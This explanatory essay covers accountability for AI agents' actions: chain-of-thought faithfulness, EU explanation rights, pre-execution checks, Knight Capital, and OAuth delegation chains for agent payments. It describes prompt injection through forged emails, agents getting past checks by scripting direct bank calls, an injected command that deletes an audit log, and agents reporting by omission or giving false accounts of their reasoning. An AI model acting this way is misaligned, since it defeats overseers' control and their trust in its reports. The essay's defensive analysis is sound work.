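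The hints were also easy to use without any visible working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this matters. When it used clues that took several steps to work out, the models nearly always showed those steps. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a complicated calculation than of a simple influence, such as an email that said "approved".

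All of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the rates may be quite different now. Newer models are not necessarily easier to read. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is about whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour, not whether the reasoning accurately explains the model's answer.

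An agent's report on its own work can also mislead by omission. If the purchasing agent could not open the approval policy and went ahead anyway, it could truthfully report "all fourteen overdue invoices paid", and the manager would have no reason to suspect that it had paid them without opening the policy.

Even if an agent honestly reported that it paid because of a message reading "approved, go ahead", the report would not show whether the finance director wrote the message. A replay would not show this either.

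### Looking inside the model

Researchers can try to avoid relying on the model's own explanation by studying its internal calculations, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic hopes this will reveal problems that include cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. The addition example came from such work. Lindsey and colleagues said at the time that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

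Some researchers now doubt that a complete account of a model is worth aiming for. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that aiming for near-complete understanding had been useless in one case study, and that a simple comparison of the model's activity on a single pair of prompts had worked. Anthropic concentrated early on on mapping the internal mechanisms of models, and now increasingly applies its methods to why real models behave as they do.

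Better tools could settle some disputes about the invoice, such as whether the new bank details or the forged email influenced the agent more. But even a full description of the model's calculations would not show whether the director's 9:10 phone call happened, because the call would have taken place outside the model.

### What explanations are good for

Most people who want an explanation of a decision want to know whether it was wrong and how to get it changed, not who authorised it. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without an explanation people cannot detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome.

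Maria's case supports this. Suppose the missed payment was a bank's mistake. She learns from the attribution that it lowered her score by 15 points, and she has the record corrected. Her score rises to 70 and she gets the loan, without anyone looking into the committee's vote. An explanation can even help uncover the problem with the vote. If the lender tells her that she needed 60 points, and someone on the committee remembers choosing 50, that person has a reason to check the minutes.

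I think the case for explanations holds up against most of the evidence, as long as people use them as leads to check and not as proof.

Explanations are least useful for establishing who authorised a decision when the decision looks correct. If a supplier's invoice was genuine, overdue and accurately recorded, an explanation of why the system paid it will show no error, even if nobody had the power to approve the payment.

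### What European law lets a person learn

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to data about themselves. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This additional right applies to decisions under Article 22, which concerns decisions made solely by automated means.

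Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle anyone to learn who authorised the decision. In a fully automated refusal, nobody approved the individual case, so the authority must come from a standing authorisation by whoever decided that the software could refuse people.

Lawyers argued for years over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not properly explained its assessment, but the Vienna city authorities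 refused to enforce the decision, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the answer, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual Maria received. The agency also had to explain why the rating it had shown CK differed from the one that led to the refusal. If it believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

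The "actually applied" standard is hard for a system built on a language model to meet, because the model may afterwards write a fluent account of a procedure it never followed, as Claude did when it explained how it had added numbers.

The judgment also does not give CK a right to learn who authorised the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score, but the phone company refused her. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not identify the person there who decided to refuse customers with low scores.

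Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation using a high-risk AI system, which the Act calls a deployer, relies on the system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, conclude that the right covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the result. A loan decision would therefore be covered if the loan officer relied heavily on a credit score. The right does not apply where another EU rule already provides it.

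The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain clearly what part the AI system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. It does not require the deployer to say who authorised the decision. A bank could explain that a credit score counted heavily and that an employee made the final decision, without naming the employee or showing that they had the authority to make it.

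Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July, but *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the general start date did not change. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions.

The right in Article 86 may be of little use for now, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the same regulation delays the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system before then. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, that credit scoring is on the list, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right if they had wanted to. The regulation also exempts operators of high-risk systems in use before the classification rules apply,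 unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption could keep an old credit-scoring system outside Article 86 well after 2027.

BEUC wants the European Commission to issue guidelines that strengthen the right. It argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, including a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. On that reading, a bank might have to describe what its loan officer did with the score. The customer would learn more about the officer's part in the decision, but would still depend on the bank's description unless the bank had kept a record of the officer's approval and authority.

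## Checking an action before it takes effect

The loan officer's approval and the finance director's phone call are weak evidence because each leaves a record only if somebody decides to make one. A pre-execution check allows, blocks or holds an action before it takes effect, and requires a record before the action can proceed. If the company had placed one between its purchasing agent and its bank, the check would have held the $48,000 payment at 9:16 until somebody entered an approval.

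### Running the $48,000 invoice through a check

The check sits between the model's tool call and the program that carries it out. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes it as a hook that the program triggers before every tool call and that must return a decision before the tool can run. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor already have such hooks. Because the hook is part of the program rather than the model's instructions, a forged email that leads the model to call a payment tool does not switch off the check.

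A payment passes through it in six steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as "send payment" with an invoice number, an amount and an account.
2. The program pauses the agent and hands the call to the check.
3. The check reads these arguments along with other facts about the call. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists the caller's identity and role, the destination, and counts of recent calls.
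4. The check evaluates the call against a numbered version of the policy and reaches a decision: allow, block or hold for a person.
5. The check writes the decision to a record store and waits for confirmation.
6. If the decision was "allow", the program runs the call with exactly the arguments that the check read.

A policy for the company's $10,000 rule could be very short:

```
policy "supplier payments", version 7

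for each call send_payment(invoice, amount, account):
    if the record store is not working:                    block
    if account differs from the supplier's file:           block
    if amount <= 10,000:                                   allow
    if an approval exists for this exact payment:          allow
    otherwise:                                             hold
```

At 9:16 the agent proposes to pay $48,000 into the supplier's new account. The record store is working. The account matches the supplier's file, because somebody changed the file the day before, so the second rule does not stop the payment. The amount is above $10,000 and there is no approval, so the check returns "hold". The agent waits while the finance director looks at the invoice.

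The check holds the $48,000 payment until a director enters an approval tied to this invoice, amount and account, even if the director has already agreed by phone. Without the check, the records were identical whether the director had agreed by phone or nobody had agreed.

The policy has obvious gaps. If the invoice had been for $9,000, the check would have let the agent pay it into the new account and recorded the payment as compliant. Five payments of $9,600 would have moved the full $48,000 the same way. The company could add a daily limit for each supplier and hold any payment to an account changed in the past week. Both rules are easy to write, but someone has to think of them before the payment is made.

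The version number matters because policies change. If the company raises its limit to $50,000 in March, an auditor reviewing the payment in June needs to know which limit applied when it was made. The company must also keep the text of version 7 and a record of who adopted it. The auditor can then trace an "allow" for a $4,000 invoice to a standing authorisation by a particular person. But if an administrator had mistyped the limit, as in Maria's loan case, the records would show compliance with a rule that nobody in authority had chosen.

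### Writing the record first

Many designs write the log entry last. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that checks a tool call, executes it, checks the output and then adds an entry to the audit log. If the server crashes after a bank accepts a payment but before the entry is written, the money has gone and the log has no record of it.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway outside the model that commits a record to an append-only store before it lets an action run. The store accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each record contains the action, the principal, the policy version, the parameters and the decision. If the gateway cannot reach the store, it refuses the action.

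Let X be the set of actions that ran through the gateway and W the set of actions with a stored record. If no action can run until the store holds its record, then

X ⊆ W

so no action that passed through the gateway lacks evidence. The reverse does not hold, because a crash after step 5 leaves a record of an allowed payment that the bank never received. That is a much smaller problem. The bank statement will show that no money moved, and the company can add a second entry for the outcome of each call.

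The guarantee depends on the store confirming that it has saved the entry. Muruaga's formal condition requires only that the store be reachable, but a reachable store can still fail to save, so the guarantee also needs the further requirement to commit the record before the action takes effect. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the store.

Muruaga reports that 99% of authorisation decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop-class processor. This figure excludes network delays and the time the evidence store takes to read and write. Decisions will take longer if a company waits for a remote store to confirm each entry, but people paying invoices probably won't notice the delay.

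### How well Aegis performed

The few milliseconds that Nian and colleagues reported for a pre-execution check came from Aegis, an open-source tool described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026). After a programmer adds two lines to an agent's code, Aegis intercepts the tool calls in the model's replies and sends them to a gateway.

The gateway first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as database commands hidden in a search term or attempts to open password files. Finally, it checks the call against the operator's own policies and blocks any call that breaks one. It can also hold a risky call for a person, who sees the full arguments and clicks "allow" or "block". The agent stays paused for up to five minutes. A finance director in a meeting may not answer in that time, so a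 company using such a tool has to decide how to treat an unanswered request.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay over 1,000 consecutive calls | Median 8.3 ms; 99% within 23.1 ms |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 wrongly stopped (1.2%) |
| 48 selected attacks | All 48 blocked |

The delay is small compared with the one to thirty seconds that a model typically takes to reply, but the researchers ran the gateway locally, and a remote one would add network time. All six false positives were legitimate database queries, such as a request for customers in France or Germany, whose "or" condition resembled a common attack. The false positive rate would therefore be much higher for an agent that writes many such queries, and might be zero for one that only pays invoices.

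The result on the 48 attacks needs the most caution. Even with a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score on 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. But the researchers drew these attacks from documented techniques rather than at random, and most belong to the same categories as the scanner's patterns, including 11 database injections, 11 prompt injections and 8 shell injections. The test shows that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they were written for, and Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants may get through. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a larger internal test of a comparable tool, whose production rules reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios and the wrong one in the other 15.

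None of the patterns would catch the $48,000 payment, because an invoice number, an amount and an account number contain no suspicious text, whoever owns the account. Aegis would stop the payment only if the company had written a policy about amounts. The paper's simplified code blocks outright any call that breaks a policy, so the company would need a different arrangement if it wanted the director to approve or reject such a payment.

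### Actions that do not reach the check

Aegis does not protect against calls made outside the software it has instrumented, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the purchasing agent can also run scripts and read a file containing the key to the bank account. It could write a short script that makes a payment by contacting the bank directly. The check would cover the request to run the script but not the payment itself.

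*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to close this gap for software engineering agents by checking the requests a program makes while it runs. It intercepts system calls, which ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and routes network requests through a proxy. The check could then let the script start but still refuse its attempt to contact the bank.

Actions can also bypass the check when they use a tool it does not recognise. The system presented in *AEGIS* (2026), which is unrelated to Aegis despite the shared name, stores a description of each tool it governs. If a tool has no description, the system treats the request as out of scope for policy enforcement. If a company connects a new payment service on Monday but does not describe it until Friday, the system will not enforce the policy on payments made through that service in between. Refusing unknown tools would prevent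 this but would break some workflows.

A company can make the check much harder to bypass by keeping the bank credential in the gateway, where the agent cannot use it alone. The company can also compare the bank's list of payments with the check's records. If the gateway stores every record before acting and nobody has tampered with the records, a payment that appears only on the bank's list must have bypassed the check.

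### Harmful actions that the rules allow

A rule can test whether an amount is above $10,000, but it cannot easily test whether the manager meant to include a particular payment in "clear the overdue invoices".

In Muruaga's system, the person who starts a session declares its purpose in advance, as a list of permitted resources and types of action. Muruaga tested the system on the assumption that an attacker had taken over the model completely, and inserted the attacker's tool call into 609 simulated runs from AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The system cut the success rate of attacks that destroyed data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated things such as calendars or scheduled payments from 90.5% to 12.1%.

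Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, and two of those altered a scheduled bank transaction. The system classed both the legitimate change and the malicious one as "write", so the declared purpose covered both. Paying a genuine invoice into a fraudster's account poses the same problem, because the manager did ask the agent to pay that supplier.

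Results were worse for attacks that need only one permitted action to cause harm. On InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks, 60.4% of the 510 "direct harm" cases got through. Muruaga treats these cases as outside the scope of the design, which controls types of action and leaves the details of each call to other checks. A company would therefore also need those checks, such as rules about amounts or accounts.

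The system did much better against harm that takes several steps. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and permission to send email, and an attacker can combine the two to steal the files. Muruaga's gateway keeps a history of the session and refuses forbidden combinations of actions. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, it stopped all 544 data-stealing cases on InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the cases succeeded. The purchasing company could likewise forbid an agent from changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier. But the history covers only one session, so the gateway would not connect the $48,000 invoice to the change somebody made to the bank details the day before.

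*AgentBouncer* instead uses a language model to judge whether each request is safe and necessary for the task. A model can consider context that a fixed rule ignores, such as the fact that paying an invoice doesn't require opening a password file. But the resulting record is harder to use as evidence. An auditor can recheck years later that $48,000 is more than $10,000, but rechecking a model's judgement that a payment was necessary raises all the earlier problems of replaying and explaining a model's output.

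Stricter checks also stop some useful work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent without Muruaga's system completed 68.8% of what users asked for. It completed 58.8% with the system and simulated human approvals, and 50.0% when the system refused everything that needed approval. A company that finds this loss too large will loosen the rules, and each exception is a new standing authorisation that should come from someone with the power to give it.

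### When the check is down

A company has to choose in advance what its agents do when the check or the record store stops working. Muruaga's gateway refuses every action in that case, which engineers call failing closed. This preserves the guarantee that every action has a record, but a broken disk can stop all of the company's payments.

Letting actions through while the check is down keeps the business running but leaves a gap in the evidence when it is most needed, because the outage may be a symptom of an attack. A fraudster who knows that payments continue without the check also has a reason to disable it.

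Stopping can also be unsafe. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić gives the example of a medical device that decides at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin. If the device withheld insulin whenever its check failed, the patient could die. Delaying a supplier payment by a few hours rarely does more than annoy the supplier, so failing closed is usually right for those payments. Whoever makes this choice for a company is authorising what the system does when a check fails, so the choice belongs in the records with the policy.

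### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Financial regulators had to deal with fast automated actions well before companies had AI agents. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access.

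The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explained why reviewing orders after the fact was inadequate. If an algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second malfunctioned, and each order was for 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule therefore requires automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake.

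One commenter on the SEC's rule suggested measuring limits against completed trades, so that a broker would block further orders only after trades had broken the limit. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they were entered, although it let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to result in a trade. Other commenters warned that the extra delay would ruin some trading strategies and drive small firms out. The SEC accepted that the rule might hurt small brokers but decided that the protection was worth it.

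Knight Capital, a large US broker, is an example of what can happen without such controls. This account comes from the SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's software was conventional and involved no language model. One program, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges.

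In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

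On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, which sent out small orders without stopping. Nobody had authorised any trading beyond the customers' 212 orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router. Those orders were fine, and the error arose afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A company that checks the manager's instruction but not the agent's tool calls has the same gap.

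An internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router. Senior staff could watch the account on a monitoring screen called PMON, which did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old function to start on those too.

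The market access rule had been in force for about a year by then. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive had signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

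### Blocking and auditing

Knight's loss supports the view that blocking matters more than auditing, because a perfect record of its 4 million trades would not have returned the money. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) calls logging after the event "completely insufficient" for autonomous systems in finance, health care and defence, and proposes suspending irreversible actions until a person approves them. An action can also destroy the evidence that an auditor needs. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an agent meant to summarise customer feedback receives a hidden instruction and issues a database command to delete a table named "audit_log".

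Mavračić, who runs a company in this field, adds that fairness requires an organisation to define what an agent may do before judging what it did, just as we would not hold an employee accountable for exceeding limits that nobody had explained. Mavračić wants the rules placed inside the deployed agent, because central platforms cannot keep up with thousands of agents. That could work if the rules run as separate software on the same device. If they are only text for the model to read, they face Muruaga's objection that a model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting".

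Nian and colleagues reply that auditing is still needed even when a system can block actions. Somebody may have to justify a refusal, an allowed action can still cause harm, and when a person overrides the check, an auditor needs to know who did it. The direct-harm cases that passed Muruaga's gateway support this argument, because a company with no further check on the details of each call could discover the harm only afterwards.

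They also argue that the two do not compete, because a check is the best place to collect evidence. It has access to the full arguments of each call at the moment of decision, and it can record refusals and retries that a log of completed actions would miss. For the $10,000 rule, it can store the approver and the approval time, the two fields whose absence made the rule impossible to audit. The SEC's rule similarly combines the functions. Brokers must block bad orders beforehand, keep a written description of their controls, and ensure that surveillance staff receive reports of completed trades immediately, so that the broker has the information it needs to control its risks. Surveillance for fraud and manipulation can follow later.

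This argument holds only for checks that keep durable records, and many checks don't keep them. Nian and colleagues themselves point to two research systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, that control agents' actions but keep the history only in memory. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that categorises work in the field, lists only one paper on recording actions so that people can judge them later.

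Aegis keeps signed records, and Nian and colleagues rate it as meeting four of their five conditions for a sound audit. Two of these researchers also helped build Aegis, so an independent assessment would be stronger evidence. Aegis only partly meets the remaining condition, responsibility. Its records identify the agent that made a call and the session in which it did so, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to the call. For the $48,000 invoice, they would show that the purchasing agent tried to send the money, but not whether it was acting for the finance manager, another agent, or somebody with no authority over the account.

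## Tracing authority from a person through a chain of agents

Investigators often lose track of who was behind a payment because of how someone connected an AI agent to the bank. The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing login. If that login belongs to the finance manager, the bank's log will list the manager as the user for everything the agent does.

The manager's own payments then become doubtful too, because nobody can distinguish them from the agent's. A manager could steal money and blame the agent, or be blamed for a mistake the agent made. The agent also gains all of the manager's permissions, which may include changing a supplier's bank details.

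Many companies instead use a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. If three agents and a nightly batch job all log in as "accounts-payable", the bank's log doesn't identify a person or show which of the four programs sent the $48,000. The company can't cut off a program it suspects without changing the password, which also stops the other three.

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, rejects both arrangements. Each agent should have its own identity with explicit limits, and when one agent hands work to another, the system should record what authority it passed on. An agent that gains authority through a shared login violates least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs.

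### Tokens that name the agent

OAuth is the standard behind the screens on which a website asks for permission to read your calendar. It lets a program use part of someone's account without having their password. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's program sends the manager to the bank's login page.
2. The manager logs in there, and the bank lists the permissions the program wants, such as "view balances" and "make payments".
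3. If the manager agrees, the bank issues an access token, a string of characters that works only for those permissions and expires after a set time.
4. The program attaches the token to each request it sends to the bank.

The bank can now log both the manager and the program, and the manager can cancel the token without changing a password. But permission to "make payments" covers $48,000 to a new account as well as $40 to an old one. The token is evidence of a broad standing authorisation, so an investigator would need other evidence that anyone approved this payment.

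A second agent complicates the record. The purchasing agent might read the invoices and leave the transfers to a payment sub-agent, which has access only to the payment tool. If the purchasing agent passes on its own token, the bank's log won't show the sub-agent's part in the payment.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, offers a way to keep both agents in the record. An agent sends the authorisation server, which issues tokens, one token for the subject (the person it acts for) and another for the actor (itself). The server returns a new token that identifies both. After the purchasing agent and then the sub-agent have each made an exchange, the bank might receive this:

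```
{
  "sub":   "finance-manager",
  "aud":   "bank",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the subject. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. An investigator can read the chain from the inside out to see that the purchasing agent passed the work to the payment sub-agent, and that both acted for the finance manager.

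The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the manager so that, as with a shared login, the bank cannot tell the agent from the person. Even when the token contains the full chain, the bank must base its decision on the subject and the current actor alone, because under the standard earlier actors are informational only. Tokens are short-lived, so the chain helps an investigator only if the bank or the company copies it into a lasting log.

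South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed adding a token for the delegation. Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who someone is. One token identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe what kind of system it is. A signed delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do for that user and when that permission expires. The bank could then check separately that the manager is real, that the agent is the one it expects, and that the manager gave this agent this task.

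They also proposed translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. This would be useful for an instruction like "clear the overdue invoices", but if the translation were wrong, the company would have a valid delegation token for something the manager didn't mean.

### When one link is missing

With a complete record, the investigator of the $48,000 payment would have three links to follow:

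```
finance manager
      |   link 1: "clear the overdue invoices"
      v
purchasing agent
      |   link 2: "pay this invoice, this amount, this account"
      v
payment sub-agent
      |   link 3: transfer request
      v
bank
```

Losing any one of them leaves a different question open.

| Missing record | What the investigator still has | What the investigator cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | An order from the purchasing agent and a matching payment | Whether the order began with the manager, a scheduled job or a forged email |
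| Link 2 | The manager's instruction and a payment by the sub-agent | Whether the sub-agent was acting on that instruction or working for another agent |
| Link 3 | An instruction and an order to pay | Whether the sub-agent sent the money or another program used the same credential |

Timestamps can help fill a gap in the chain. If the manager typed the instruction at 9:14 and the sub-agent paid at 9:16, the two are probably connected. The inference is much weaker if the sub-agent serves twenty other agents and makes a payment every few seconds.

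Besides the three links, Tallam would want the trace to show what authority the manager held when the work began, which data each agent read and under what permission, and which agent combined the results. An outside reviewer should be able to reach a conclusion from this trace alone, without running the agents again or looking up current permissions. A person's permissions, like a company's policies, may have changed by the time of the review.

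### Authority that can only shrink

Nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they have. Engineers call the rule attenuation, and Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes it a basic part of the design. The authority of the last agent in a chain is the intersection of what everyone in the chain may do:

E = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

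Here C₁ is the set of actions open to the person at the start, Cₖ is the set open to the last agent, and expired permissions do not count. The purchasing company might have these limits:

| | Largest payment without further approval | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | $10,000 | Approved suppliers |
| Purchasing agent | $10,000 | Approved suppliers with overdue invoices |
| Payment sub-agent | $60,000 | Anyone |

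The sub-agent has a generous limit because an administrator set it up to serve the whole company. When it works for this manager through this purchasing agent, the intersection of their permissions allows payments of up to $10,000 to approved suppliers with overdue invoices. The $48,000 payment exceeds that limit, so it would need a separate grant that starts with someone who has the authority to approve it, such as the finance director.

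According to Tallam, existing authorisation software usually reduces such a chain to a single member, typically the most recent caller. Here that would be the sub-agent, whose own limit is $60,000, so the software would allow the payment. The log would correctly record that the caller was within its limit.

Token exchange does not solve this by itself, because RFC 8693 lets a client request a narrower token but leaves the authorisation server's policy to determine how much authority each new token carries. Some newer designs build the narrowing into the token. Tallam's paper on authorisation propagation describes one by Prakash (2026), in which each agent adds an entry to a chain and can only reduce the authority it received. Checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

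In the five-plane design, one component considers the whole chain before deciding whether to allow an action, and existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data enforce the decision. The system then records the decision and what each control did in one tamper-evident record. For the invoice, an investigator could start from the record of a decision that considered the manager, the purchasing agent and the sub-agent together, instead of matching up four logs that each cover only part of the chain.

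In every trial of the core decision software, the narrowing worked and the evidence could be reconstructed. Each decision took a few millionths of a second. These results show that the software does what its design specifies, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system on live agents, and supports its general guarantees with structural arguments instead of formal proofs.

Narrowing also limits the damage from a forged email, because an agent that acts on the email still has no more authority than the chain gives it. But like the $10,000 rule, narrowing would not stop a $9,000 payment to the supplier's new account.

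### Authority that expires or adds up

A chain of authority can become invalid while an agent is still working. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a system that keeps running after the reason for its authorisation has changed or disappeared. For example, the company might dismiss the manager while the purchasing agent is still working through the invoices.

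Short-lived tokens are the usual remedy, but agents can do a lot in a short time. If a token lasts T minutes, the agent makes v payments a minute, and the bank checks only the expiry time, then a company that withdraws its permission just after the token is issued may still see up to

v × T

further payments. With 20 payments a minute and a 30-minute token, that is 600. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin (2026) that limits the number of actions instead. If the agent has to renew its permission after every n actions, at most n can follow the withdrawal, however fast the agent works. Parakhin found that this reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. A limit of five would suit the invoice agent well, since a manager would barely notice two or three renewals in fourteen payments.

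Agents can also cause problems while staying within their permissions. In an example from Tallam, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. One agent splits up the task, another retrieves documents and a third writes the summary. The retrieval agent can enter the deal room but not a restricted workspace that contains a memo about a possible liability. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but presenting it as complete would be misleading. In other cases, an agent is allowed to read each of two documents, but together they reveal something that the person who asked has no right to know. Tallam considers this second problem unsolved in general, and none of the systems in the review satisfies all seven of Tallam's requirements.

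Ordinary software faults can break the chain without an attacker. Tallam describes two from a commercial AI platform. In the first, a gateway was supposed to limit each user to one workspace. When it failed to connect a user's session to the workspace, it silently gave the session global scope. In the second, the software reported that a user had successfully entered a workspace even though the step that should have limited their access had failed. Users believed their access was limited when it wasn't.

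Engineers fixed the first fault by making the system refuse the request whenever the connection fails. Before that fix, a log that recorded only who had logged in would have looked normal, because the users were genuine. An investigator would have needed a record of the scope that actually applied to each request.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose computer security guidance many companies follow, is still working out how to handle agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents and asked for comments. NIST has since started a series of blog posts on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for building systems to manage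 agents' identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST's blog posts are not binding, and a company that followed them could not use that to show a court it had met a NIST standard. The posts may still influence what auditors expect, as NIST's earlier security guidance has. For now, payment companies have produced more detailed rules than NIST has, at least for purchases.

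### Buying two tickets for up to $200

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Its central document is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do for its principal and within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for what the agent buys and another for how it pays. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

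Suppose Ana wants two tickets for Friday's concert, will pay up to $200 in total, and does not want to watch for them to go on sale. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe how such a purchase works:

1. Ana tells her shopping agent what she wants, and it drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate covers two tickets, a list of acceptable ticket types and an approved seller. The payment mandate has a limit of $200.
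2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows Ana the mandates. She confirms them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs them for her. She can now put her phone away.
3. The agent finds two tickets at $93 each. The seller signs a checkout for $186.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
5. The credential provider, which could be Ana's digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token.
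6. The seller checks the checkout mandates against the current basket and starts the payment.
7. The seller's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the seller signs one for the order.

In simplified form, the two payment mandates might look like this:

```
OPEN, signed for Ana
    amount:     0 to 20000 cents, USD
    payee:      City Tickets
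    belongs to: hash of the open checkout mandate
    agent key:  K
    expires:    Friday, 18:00

CLOSED, signed with key K
    amount:     18600 cents, USD
    payee:      City Tickets
    checkout:   hash of the seller's signed checkout
    closes:     hash of the open mandate
```

The credential provider checks that 18,600 is no more than 20,000, that the payee matches and that the agent signed with key K. The open mandate includes the key so that a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Ana's approval to a different basket.

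The seller checks the other half. A basket would fail if it contained three tickets or a ticket type not on Ana's list. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so the seller need not learn that Ana was willing to pay up to $200. Either side must treat any limit it does not understand as failed, and can ask for Ana to return to approve the purchase directly.

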